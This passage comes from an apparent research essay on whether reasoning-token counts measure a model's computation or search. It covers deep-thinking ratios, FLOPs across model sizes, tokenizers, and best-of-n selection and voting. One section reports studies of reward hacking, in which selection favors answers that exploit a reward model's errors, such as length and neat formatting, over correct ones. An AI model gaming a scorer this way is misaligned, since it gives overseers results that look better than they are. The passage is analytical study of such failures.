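Chen and colleagues then compared the deep-thinking ratio with token counts on three sets of competition mathematics problems and GPQA Diamond. They tested eight model variants, counting each effort setting of the two GPT-OSS models as a separate variant, and drew 25 answers to each question. For each variant and benchmark, they sorted the answers by ratio into five equal groups, calculated each group's accuracy, and correlated it with the ratio. They did the same for token length. Averaged over all 32 combinations, the correlation with accuracy was 0.69 for the ratio and −0.59 for token length, so longer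 answers were usually less accurate. Length correlated positively with accuracy in only three combinations, all with GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, where extra tokens may have been most useful.

These correlations are limited evidence. Each is calculated from only five averages, so it could be close to −1 even if length hardly mattered, for example if accuracy fell steadily from 80 percent in the shortest group to 76 percent in the longest. The ratio's correlation also depends on how researchers compare the predictions. On one mathematics benchmark, it was 0.87 with the Jensen–Shannon divergence but −0.70 with the KL divergence. Simply preferring shorter answers gives a correlation of 0.59, so the ratio's advantage over length is modest.

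Despite its name, the ratio reflects how late predictions settle, not how much computation a model performs. GPT-OSS-120B runs every token through all 36 layers, whether the prediction settles at layer 5 or layer 35, and the layers after the settling point may prepare information that later tokens use. A high ratio therefore doesn't refute the second premise, that each token stands for about the same amount of computation.

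The ratio is also a share of all tokens, so it can fall while the number of deep-thinking tokens rises. Chen and colleagues show two answers by GPT-OSS-120B to the same geometry problem. The correct answer has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0 percent, or about 700 deep-thinking tokens. The wrong answer has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9 percent, or about 3,900 deep-thinking tokens, more than five times as many.

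Chen and colleagues saw the same effect when they changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B. Higher effort gave better accuracy but a lower ratio, whereas within each setting a higher ratio went with better accuracy. Across these settings, token count would have been a better guide to accuracy than the ratio. They suggest that at higher effort the model spreads its work over a longer chain, with less revision at each token, and they caution against comparing ratios between models or settings.

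Another of their results suggests that the ratio reflects something present from the start of an answer rather than accumulated effort. They used the ratio to choose the best half of 48 answers to each question, then took a majority vote among those. On one mathematics benchmark, the vote was right on 94.7 percent of problems when they calculated the ratio from only the first 50 tokens of each answer, and on 94.0 percent when they used the whole answers, which averaged about 6,400 tokens.

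### Why longer answers are more often wrong

Difficulty can explain why longer traces go with wrong answers, because models both write more and make more mistakes on harder questions. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) found both effects when they gave models 21 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels of difficulty. From the easiest level to the hardest, GPT-5's average output grew from about 4,200 tokens to 19,900, while its accuracy fell from 84 to 6 percent. Kimi K2's average output grew from 10,600 tokens to 61,300, and its accuracy fell from 77 to 1 percent. These results are not evidence that GPT-5 would have solved the hardest puzzles by writing less.

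When researchers pool answers to easy and hard questions, the correlation can even have the opposite sign from the effect of length on each question. A made-up example with two questions shows how:

| Attempts | Tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, shorter | 2,000 | 90% |
| Easy question, longer | 4,000 | 95% |
| Hard question, shorter | 10,000 | 20% |
| Hard question, longer | 20,000 | 30% |

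On either question, longer attempts succeed more often. Across all four rows, the correlation between tokens and accuracy is −0.79.

Question difficulty may confound Chen and colleagues' correlations. They grouped the sampled answers by length, and they describe no step that keeps each question's answers together or adjusts for its difficulty. The longest group therefore probably contains mostly answers to the hardest questions. The average correlation of −0.59 shows that longer answers tend to be less accurate, but not whether a longer attempt at the same question does worse. Difficulty could also affect their deep-thinking correlations, since easier questions might produce higher ratios.

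Their voting experiment comes closer to a fair comparison, because it divides 48 answers to the same question by length. They took a majority vote among the longest half and another among the shortest half. The percentages of questions answered correctly were:

| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B, longest half | GPT-OSS-120B, shortest half | Qwen3-4B, longest half | Qwen3-4B, shortest half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
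| AIME 2025 | 86.7 | 87.3 | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 52.7 | 63.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.2 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 68.2 |

The shorter half did better every time. The average gap was only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 5 for the smaller Qwen model. So mixing questions does not fully explain the negative relationship, though for GPT-OSS-120B the relationship looks much weaker than a correlation of −0.59 might suggest.

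Han-yu Wang (not Hu's co-author) separated the two effects in the MIT data in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026). Wang calls a system's response to differences between problems "difficulty registration", and how it distributes further work once it meets difficulty "deliberation allocation". On the colored-grid problems, failed traces were about 2.2 times as long as successful ones overall, but only about 26 percent longer among attempts at the same problem. Most of the overall gap therefore arose because the models failed more often on problems that drew longer traces.

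On everyday physical and social questions, failed traces were about 39 percent longer than successful ones for the same question. On a third task, which asked about relations between items, successful traces were longer when the models were analyzed alone but shorter when people were included in the analysis. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task. People showed a different pattern on the grids, where their successful attempts took about 27 percent longer than failed ones at the same problem, partly because they sometimes gave up early.

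Wang had only one run per model and problem, so the analysis compares different models on the same problem. It does not show what happens when one model writes more on some attempts than on others. Chen and colleagues' split compares runs of one model, but it leaves cause and effect unclear. A model that makes an early mistake may write thousands of tokens trying to recover. In the failed attempt from the geometry example, the model eventually stops looking for a rational solution and submits a guess. Such an attempt is long because the model was already in trouble, and cutting it short would not have prevented the mistake.

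Wang proposes an experiment that would settle the matter. Researchers would assign token budgets at random to repeated runs of one model on one problem, ask for an answer when the budget runs out, and measure

p(correct | do(B = b), model, item)

where B is the budget and "do" means that the researchers set it, instead of letting the model choose its own length. If accuracy rises with b, the extra computation helps even though long traces fail more often. If it levels off while the traces keep growing, the later tokens add little. Some experiments that push models to reason longer have found accuracy falling.

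A persistent model might also be following a sensible rule. Wang's account uses the ticket buyer's rule, which weighs the likely gain from each step against the effort it takes. An agent that follows this rule may work for a long time on a problem it never solves, because each step looked worthwhile beforehand. But the rule depends on what the agent values. If training has rewarded some feature of long responses other than correctness, the model may keep writing when it no longer has a chance of finding a better answer.

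### What the extra tokens contain

The third premise is about search, so what a long trace contains matters, in addition to its effect on accuracy. Berdoz and colleagues turned traces from puzzle solving into graphs. They had language models extract each claim from a trace, such as "this cell contains a tent", and draw an arrow from it to every claim derived from it. A program checked the claims against the puzzle. For solved puzzles, they could then separate the claims that led to the solution from those made afterward as checks.

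They also calculated what they call reasoning efficiency. Imagine giving equal weight to all the claims that start a line of reasoning and letting it flow along the arrows, dividing equally wherever a claim leads to several others. The efficiency is high if the flow passes through few claims and low if it spreads over many:

η = (log V − H) / (log V − log C)

V is the number of claims in the graph, H is the entropy of the flow, and C is the smallest number of claims that states the solution. In a trace with 100 claims and a solution that needs 10, η is 0 if the flow spreads evenly over all 100 claims, 0.3 if it spreads evenly over 50, and 1 if it spreads evenly over 10.

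This efficiency had almost no correlation with token count (−0.05), so a trace's length is a poor guide to whether its reasoning is focused or scattered. The result is weaker evidence about the amount of search. Berdoz and colleagues designed η to factor out the size of the graph, which partly explains the near-zero correlation. A scattered trace may also contain more search than a focused one, since exploring many possibilities spreads the flow.

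Longer traces contained proportionally more checking, a finding more useful for the third premise. The correlation between token count and the ratio of checking claims to solution claims was 0.53. Checking is part of search when it helps a model decide between candidates. But a model that verifies a solution three times after finding it uses more tokens without considering any new candidates. The models that extracted the reasoning steps also made mistakes, which limits the method. Of 200 steps the researchers inspected by hand, 75.5 percent were entirely correct by a strict standard.

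Wang also compared the wording of failed and successful traces of similar length. On the grid problems, failed traces contained more expressions of doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm". On the relational problems, their rate of phrase repetition was 7.4 percentage points higher. Expressions of doubt may accompany a real change of approach, but repetition is harder to count as search because a model that repeats itself is probably not considering anything new.

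Some reasoning tokens may have no effect on the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study of open reasoning models by researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley. Between 30 and 60 percent of the steps in the models' traces had minimal causal effect on their answers to mathematics questions, and removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. A token count still includes those steps. Some of them may have been search, though, because trying and abandoning an approach can also leave the final answer unchanged.

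## Larger models that need fewer tokens

The second premise is that each token stands for about the same amount of computation. This is plausible within one model but much harder to defend across models of different sizes.

### Converting tokens to operations

Running a network mostly means multiplying numbers by its weights and adding up the products. Researchers count this work in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The weights that the network uses for any one token are its active parameters. Each takes one multiplication and one addition, so generating T tokens takes roughly this many FLOPs:

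2 × active parameters × T

In a dense model, nearly all the weights are active for each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides part of each layer into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, so each token takes about 34 billion FLOPs. A token from the dense Qwen3.5-9B takes about 18 billion.

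The formula leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each new token to the text before it. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, add it as a second term:

2PL + rD(2QL + L²)

P is the number of active parameters, L is the number of generated tokens, and Q is the length of the prompt. D is the amount of data the model stores about each token, and r is how many times it uses that data for each new token. Because of the L² term, each token takes slightly more computation than the one before.

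The difference grows with the length of the trace. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) estimates that attention accounts for about 12 percent of the FLOPs at a length of 4,000 tokens and more than half at 32,000. A token written after 32,000 others therefore takes more than twice as much computation as one near the start, so the second premise is only approximately true even within one model.

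The simple formula also leaves out the computation needed to read the prompt. An agent that reads 100,000 tokens of code and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning does most of its computation while reading, unless the software has saved the results from an earlier request.

### A small model that computes more than a large one

Du, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *OckBench*, tested 37 models and effort settings on 200 problems in mathematics, coding and science. They recorded accuracy and the average number of tokens, counting reasoning and answer together. Four of the models belong to the Qwen3.5 family. Applying the simple formula to their token counts gives the last column:

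| Model | Active parameters | Average tokens | Accuracy | FLOPs per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 116,222 | 21.5% | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 43,364 | 46.0% | 0.26 × 10¹⁵ |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 23,554 | 53.5% | 0.47 × 10¹⁵ |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 17 billion | 26,178 | 67.5% | 0.89 × 10¹⁵ |

The 9B model wrote more than four times as many tokens as the 397B model and solved less than a third as many problems. Each of the larger model's tokens took nearly twice as much computation, but its total computation was still less than half the smaller model's. Someone who measured optimization by either tokens or FLOPs would conclude that the weaker model was optimizing harder.

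The 35B model uses a third as many parameters per token as the 9B model, yet it solved more than twice as many problems with an eighth of the computation. But it has nearly four times as many parameters in total, which gives it more room to store what it learned in training.

The gaps would probably be smaller on ordinary questions. Du and colleagues started with questions that models solved between 10 and 90 percent of the time, then kept those on which token counts varied most. They also had the models always choose the most likely next token, which can make a model repeat itself. The 9B model averaged about 200,000 tokens on the mathematics problems and solved 9 percent of them, so many of those traces may have been repetitive.

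The smaller model did best on science, where it solved 50 percent of the problems with 37,287 tokens on average, while the 397B model solved 67.5 percent with 12,355. Even there, the smaller model did about 1.6 times as much computation as the 397B model by the simple formula. Including attention would probably widen the gap, because attention adds the most computation to long traces.

### Search paid for in training

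The larger model may need less computation because training already did part of the search. If it has learned which method suits a type of problem, it doesn't have to try others in its trace. Converting token counts to run-time FLOPs corrects for the size of the network, but still leaves out this earlier search.

Training can also shorten a model's traces without changing its size. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 40.7 percent with an average of 5,890 tokens. After further training, it scored 42.3 percent with 2,023. Another method shortened the original model's traces without retraining it. This method used 1,891 tokens, and so almost as much run-time computation as the retrained model, but scored only 16.0 percent.

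Commercial models show similar changes. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 28,582 tokens on OckBench, while Opus 4.7 averaged 7,481 with nearly the same accuracy. Anthropic doesn't disclose parameter counts, so a change in model size could explain part of that drop. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) attributes some of the GPT‑5.6 family's efficiency to training that rewarded both success and efficiency so that the model would take "a more direct path through a task".

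Companies have a strong financial reason to move search into training, because they pay for training once but for run-time computation on every request. If an extra 10²¹ FLOPs of training saves 10¹⁵ FLOPs per answer, the savings equal the extra training after a million answers. For comparison, OpenAI reports a billion active users.

This weakens the argument that penalizing thinking would produce restraint. A penalty on run-time computation discourages further search, but it doesn't affect plans that the model can already recall. A cap has the same weakness. A limit of 30,000 tokens or 10¹⁵ FLOPs would mostly interrupt the weaker model. Under either limit, the average OckBench attempt by Qwen3.5-397B-A17B would finish, but the average attempt by Qwen3.5-9B would not.

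Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can also move search into the weights. A developer could let a large model reason at length, keep only its final answers, and train a second model to give those answers directly. If the second model learns from the full traces instead, it will probably write long traces too. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on R1's traces. The model averaged 41,415 tokens on OckBench's mathematics problems and solved 14.5 percent of them. Du and colleagues then trained it further with a length penalty, which cut the average to 23,671 tokens and raised accuracy to 15.5 percent.

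They also shortened traces without new training by averaging the weights of two versions of Qwen3-4B, 60 to 40. One version had been trained to reason at length and the other to answer directly. The mixture used 12,092 tokens, down from the reasoning version's 27,238, and its accuracy fell from 22 to 20 percent. The direct version used about as many tokens as the mixture but solved only 13.5 percent, so the mixture's weights evidently kept much of what reasoning training had added.

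### Trading model size for longer traces

In 2024, before most of today's reasoning models existed, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared using a larger model with letting a smaller one do more computation on each question. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) summarizes their finding that, on many tasks, a smaller model with extra run-time computation did better than a larger one answering in a single attempt.

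Later results partly agree. Prucs and colleagues tested 19 open models on five sets of math and science problems. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched the accuracy of models with 30 billion or more by writing longer traces, while using less total computation. This is the reverse of the comparison between Qwen3.5-9B and the 397B model.

Differences in training make such comparisons hard to interpret. On AIME 2025, a math competition, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B solved 76.7 percent of the problems, while Google's Gemma 3 27B, a non-reasoning model nearly seven times as large, solved 26.7 percent. But the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-4B solved 50 percent, so Qwen's advantage did not come only from reasoning training.

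Sadhukhan and colleagues argue that earlier studies, including Snell's, made small models look more efficient than they are because they counted only FLOPs. For every new token, the chip must also load the data stored about all earlier ones, and in long traces this can take more time than the arithmetic. This puts small models at a disadvantage because the stored data shrinks much less than the model does. Qwen3-0.6B takes up 1.2 gigabytes but needs 3.5 gigabytes to store data about 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B has over fifty times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes for the same number of tokens.

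When memory is counted along with FLOPs, they recommend moving to a model of about 14 billion parameters before lengthening the reasoning traces. In another model family, the threshold was about 7 billion. When only FLOPs are counted, every model size was the best choice at some FLOP budget.

Their correction helps estimate time and cost, but loading stored data is not itself search, so FLOPs remain the better unit for run-time computation. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) compared models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters and found that large models giving short answers generally did better, and finished sooner, than small ones reasoning at length. The 4-billion-parameter model could sometimes match the largest by generating more tokens. The number of extra tokens needed to make up for a smaller model therefore depends on the task and the models' training, so no fixed conversion rate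 would make their token counts comparable.

### Luna and Sol

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduces what the company describes as three sizes of model: Sol, the flagship; Terra, the middle model; and Luna, the cheapest. Raschka reports that Luna uses about 80 percent more tokens than Sol for similar performance. Raschka attributes this to more capable models making fewer mistakes and backtracking less, much as a well-prepared student needs less scratch paper in an exam.

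The gap can be much wider. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines ten evaluations into an overall index. In its *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, Sol at medium effort scores 39 and averages about 8,000 output tokens per task, including 3,000 for reasoning. In its *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)*, Luna at its highest setting scores 38 and averages 41,000 output tokens, including 28,000 for reasoning. The two pages use slightly different versions of the index, but Luna's score differs by only a point between them. At these settings, Luna writes about five times as many tokens as Sol in total and about nine times as many reasoning tokens.

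Even so, Luna may do less computation than Sol. OpenAI has not published the models' parameter counts. By the simple formula, if Luna uses 80 percent more tokens, it does less computation when Sol has more than 1.8 times as many active parameters. If Luna uses five times as many tokens, Sol must have more than five times as many active parameters for Luna to do less.

Prices are an unreliable substitute for the missing parameter counts because they also reflect demand, hardware and profit margins. Du and colleagues estimate that the output for all 200 OckBench problems cost $3.50 with Qwen3.5-9B and $12.30 with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, although the larger model did less than half as much computation. At launch, OpenAI charged five times as much per token for Sol as for Luna, and Luna cost less per task in the comparison above, at $0.18 against $0.50. Luna did not necessarily use less computation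 per task.

The best choice also depends on whether someone wants to save tokens or money. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) places Sol, but not Luna, among the models that no other model beats with fewer tokens. Both are among the models that no other model beats at a lower cost per task. More recently, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1's score with about a third as many tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

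### Comparisons that survive

Within a single model, the count can still be informative. On Artificial Analysis's index, Sol improves steadily as its effort setting rises:

| Effort setting | Reasoning tokens per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 837 | 33 |
| Medium | 3,000 | 39 |
| High | 6,000 | 42 |
| Extra high | 10,000 | 44 |
| Max | 17,000 | 47 |

Each doubling of the reasoning tokens comes with a gain of about three points. The network is the same throughout, so more tokens mean more computation. The reasoning trace may not account for the whole gain, because the setting also increases the other text Sol writes, including tool calls.

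In some comparisons between models, FLOPs track accuracy better than token counts do. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (2025) tested models on a kind of logic programming and found that Qwen3-14B scored higher than Qwen3-8B with traces of almost the same length. The larger model does about 1.75 times as much computation per token. Among the three mixture-of-experts models on OckBench, FLOPs also rise with accuracy, whereas the model that uses the fewest tokens comes second in accuracy. Three models are little evidence, though, and their total number of weights rises in the same order, so the gains may come from stored knowledge instead of run-time computation.

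FLOPs therefore measure run-time computation better than tokens do when models differ in size. They are most informative about search when the models have similar training, but even then a model may use part of its computation to repeat itself.

### Different tokenizers

Comparing model families adds another problem, because each family may have its own tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. One tokenizer might treat a four-digit number as two tokens and another as four. Suppose two models, each with 10 billion active parameters, write the same proof, one in 10,000 tokens and the other in 11,000. The second model does about 10 percent more computation, so the counts are a fair guide to FLOPs. But they make its proof look longer, even though the text is identical.

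Du and colleagues measured this effect by running several tokenizers on the complete output of one model. The totals differed by at most 10 percent. Tokenizer differences therefore can't explain the largest gaps on OckBench, where DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 26 times as many tokens as GPT-5.4 for nearly the same accuracy.

Token counts can also depend on how the software running the model counts them. *InfoOrgBench* (2026) tests how well agents organize scattered information, and it takes its token counts from the programs that run the agents. On one group of tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol used about five times as many tokens as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and scored 3.2 points higher. On another, Sol used about four times as many and scored 27.1 points higher. The programs' counts are not fully comparable, according to the study, but the benefit of the extra tokens clearly varied by task.

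Language can change the reasoning-token count even within one model. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, note that the same content may take more tokens in one language than in another, and that reasoning models often mix languages in their traces. They have designed an experiment that gives a model the same problems in eight languages and varies the language of the question separately from the language of the reasoning. This would help show how much of a higher count comes from splitting the same text into more tokens and how much comes from longer reasoning.

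## Parallel sampling with selection

A developer can put more computation into a problem by having the model answer it 16 times and keeping one of the answers. The token count per reasoning trace stays the same, but the total grows 16-fold. The counted tokens therefore cover nearly all of the run-time computation only if they include the traces behind the discarded answers.

### Ways to choose among several answers

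Best-of-n generates n answers independently and keeps the one a scorer rates highest. The answers differ because the software picks each token partly at random. When the answers are programs, the scorer might be a set of tests. It can also be a language model acting as a judge, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how good an answer is.

Majority voting needs no scorer because the software returns the most common final answer. This works when the answer is a number or a choice from a list, but not for essays, since no two will be identical.

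In a tournament, a judge compares answers in pairs and the better one advances. Finding a winner among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons, and a judge that is a reasoning model may write a trace for each. The model can also read all the attempts and then write a final answer. In *HeavySkill* (2026), this method consistently beat majority voting and could recover the right answer even when most of the 16 attempts were wrong. In a multi-agent system, a lead agent gives tasks to several sub-agents that work in parallel, then combines their results.

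Suppose each of 16 traces has 5,000 tokens. Voting and best-of-16 with automatic tests each use 80,000 reasoning tokens in total. A tournament whose judge writes 1,000 tokens for each of 15 comparisons uses 95,000. In all three cases, the longest trace has 5,000 tokens.

### Which tokens providers count

xAI's *Model Capabilities* states that customers using the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20 pay for the tokens of the leading agent and every sub-agent, including reasoning tokens. According to OpenRouter, which resells access to the model, low and medium effort use 4 agents, while high and extra-high effort use 16. Going from medium to high effort could therefore quadruple the total token count even if each agent wrote no more than before.

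Customers can also run the attempts themselves as separate requests. Each response then comes with its own token count, and any output limit applies to each request, so a limit of 5,000 tokens would not stop someone from sending a thousand requests.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) describes work at the UK's AI Security Institute that used both kinds of limit. Models were allowed 16,000 reasoning tokens each time the software called them. Each attempt at a task, which could include many calls, was also limited to a total of 5 to 30 million tokens, counting everything the model read and wrote.

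Even a total token count may leave out the tokens used to choose among answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* that few earlier comparisons counted selection in the same budget as the answers. Their own budget counts every call to the model, including those that judge or criticize an answer.

### Tokens grow faster than selection pressure

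Best-of-n shifts a model's output toward answers that score higher, and the KL divergence measures how far. To calculate it, we can rank all the answers the model might give by score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sampled answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. The best answer's position therefore has probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single answer.

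The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between these densities, taken over the answers that best-of-n selects:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

For the best of n answers, ln u averages −1/n, so

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Sampling 16 traces of 5,000 tokens each takes 80,000 tokens and gives a divergence of 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits. Sampling 1,024 traces takes 5.12 million tokens and gives 5.93 nats, or 8.56 bits. The token total is 64 times as large, but the divergence is only 3.2 times as large, because each doubling of n doubles the tokens and adds just under one bit. The total token count therefore makes the selection look much stronger than it is, and the count for a single trace doesn't reflect the selection at all.

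*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound, though many earlier papers had treated it as exact. It is exact if attempts never tie. Identical answers always tie, so the formula can be far off for short answers, but it is usually close for long texts, which rarely come out the same twice. The paper gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Always choosing the better one doubles its probability, which is a divergence of one bit. The divergence can't exceed one bit however many attempts are made, but the formula gives 8.56 bits for 1,024 attempts.

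A simpler limit holds for any way of choosing among n independent answers. An answer has to appear among the n to be selected, so selection can make it at most n times as likely as in a single attempt. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1/n of answers has the same limit. With 1,024 attempts, an answer with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt could have at most about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being selected.

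### Finding the right answer among the candidates

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95 percent chance in 300. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt. High coverage is useful only if there is a way to identify a correct attempt.

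Yang and colleagues therefore split final accuracy into coverage and the share of covered problems on which the selector picks a correct answer. They gave 100 programming tasks to each of five inexpensive models, which wrote three programs per task. They then applied different selection rules to the same programs:

| Method | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| A single attempt, for comparison | 419 |
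| The model judges its own three programs | 376 |
| The same, but keeping the first program if the judge names none | 437 |
| Keep the program that passes the most public examples | 453 |

The model judge used extra tokens and did worse than a single attempt, mainly because it often failed to return a usable choice. Running the public examples required no model tokens for selection and used 12 to 49 percent fewer tokens overall than judging. On mathematics problems, which had no examples to run, the judge with the same fallback got 186 of 292 right and majority voting got 182.

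*InfoOrgBench* shows how much depends on the selector when no automatic test is available. The paper reports results from running GPT-5.6 Terra three times on each task. Combining the runs by consensus lowered the average score by 0.2 points, while a majority vote raised it by 0.5. Picking the best run with the help of the reference answer raised it by 4.5. All three methods used the same runs, so most of the possible gain depended on the reference answer, which the model did not have.

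*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that majority voting settles on the model's most common answer as the number of attempts grows, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. Sixteen attempts will almost certainly include the right answer, but more attempts make that particular wrong answer more likely to win the vote. Voting can still pick the right answer when the model is usually wrong, if its errors are scattered over many different answers.

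Attempts by the same model also tend to share mistakes, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) estimates the effective number of votes as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of attempts and ρ the average correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth about 2.6 independent votes. A thousand would be worth only 3.3, although they use 125 times as many tokens as eight.

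Reasoning can make this problem worse. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected 74,944 answers from models with reasoning mode on or off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Reasoning may make each attempt more accurate, but it also makes agreement between attempts weaker evidence that they are right.

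Much of the token total in a vote may also be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues matched or beat ordinary voting with about half the tokens by stopping attempts early if they had a low deep-thinking ratio. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) stops the remaining attempts once a few short ones have finished. This method also beat voting over all the attempts when both used the same number of thinking tokens.

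### Selecting by a flawed score

Best-of-n favors answers that the scorer overrates as well as answers that are really better. Sampling more candidates raises the chance that one of them exploits a mistake in the scorer. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimization.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when answers are selected with an imperfect reward model. Having people grade every answer would have been impractical, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on preference labels from the gold model, then selected answers with a proxy and scored the selected answers with the gold model. As selection became stronger, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

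A made-up example shows why. Suppose an answer's true value equals its position u in the scorer's ranking, except that the top 1 percent of answers are worthless tricks that fool the scorer. The average value of the selected answer is then n/(n + 1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹. With 5,000 tokens per trace:

| Attempts | Total tokens | KL divergence | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 0 bits | 0.49 |
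| 10 | 50,000 | 2.0 bits | 0.81 |
| 100 | 500,000 | 5.2 bits | 0.36 |
| 1,024 | 5,120,000 | 8.6 bits | Almost 0 |

Selection mostly avoids bad answers up to about ten attempts, but beyond that it increasingly selects answers that use the tricks. Traces are the same length in every row, so limiting their length would not prevent this.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, average true quality can switch between rising and falling at most once as the number of samples, n, grows. The paper calls reward hacking inevitable, but its theorem also allows quality to rise steadily, fall steadily, or fall and then rise. Which of these happens depends on how the scorer's errors relate to its ranking.

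They also repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with a small language model, which had generated 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They trained some proxies on comparisons with 25 percent label noise, to imitate disagreement among human judges. Again, the gold score could peak and then fall as the number of candidates grew.

One remedy, soft best-of-n, generates the same candidates but chooses among them at random, giving higher-scoring ones a better chance. In a test where the proxy was misleading only for the top 5 percent of answers, a well-tuned version with around 50 or more candidates improved the true score by about 10 percent over ordinary best-of-n. The two methods generate the same number of tokens but differ in how much they exploit the proxy's errors.

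Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the damage in correct answers instead of a gold score. They had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model without a reasoning mode, answer each question up to 512 times and let a reward model choose. Accuracy peaked at some smaller number of attempts and then fell:

| Benchmark | Peak accuracy | Accuracy with 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|
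| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Two examples suggest that the reward model favored length and neat formatting over correctness. One question gave the amount of laundry Sarah does and asked for the difference between the amounts David and Raymond do. Raymond does half as much as Sarah, but one long, neatly numbered answer used half of David's amount instead. The reward model ranked that answer first out of 1,000. For another question, it ranked a short, correct answer 976th.

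To counter this, Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal state on typical answers. They subtracted its prediction error from the score, because the error is larger for unusual answers. With 512 attempts, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 71.5 to 81.1 percent. The method for generating answers had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from the selector.

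Automatic tests can also have exploitable errors. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a best-of-n selector that breaks a task into requirements and gathers evidence on each. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, the selector identified solutions that the benchmark's grader had wrongly accepted. A selector that relied on that grader could have chosen them.

Voting has no scorer to exploit. A trick that appears in one attempt out of 1,000 gets one vote, whereas best-of-1,000 will choose it if it earns the highest score. But voting doesn't protect against a mistake that the model makes most of the time, and more attempts make the vote more likely to select that mistake.

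### Many short traces or one long one

If total tokens measured optimization, ten traces of 3,000 tokens should accomplish about as much as one of 30,000. Experimental results conflict on which is better, partly because researchers lengthen the single trace in different ways.

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) extended the traces of small reasoning models by inserting "Wait" whenever a model would have stopped. In one case, accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 percent as the average trace grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 percent at about 16,000. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, voting over several independent traces was up to 22 percent more accurate than extending a single trace. Forced extension is a weak test of long reasoning, since the models would otherwise have finished earlier.

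*L1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach models to control the length of their reasoning. One long trace from these models almost always beat majority voting with the same number of tokens. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) similarly found that attempts that build on earlier ones beat independent attempts in 43 of 45 comparisons with equal computation.

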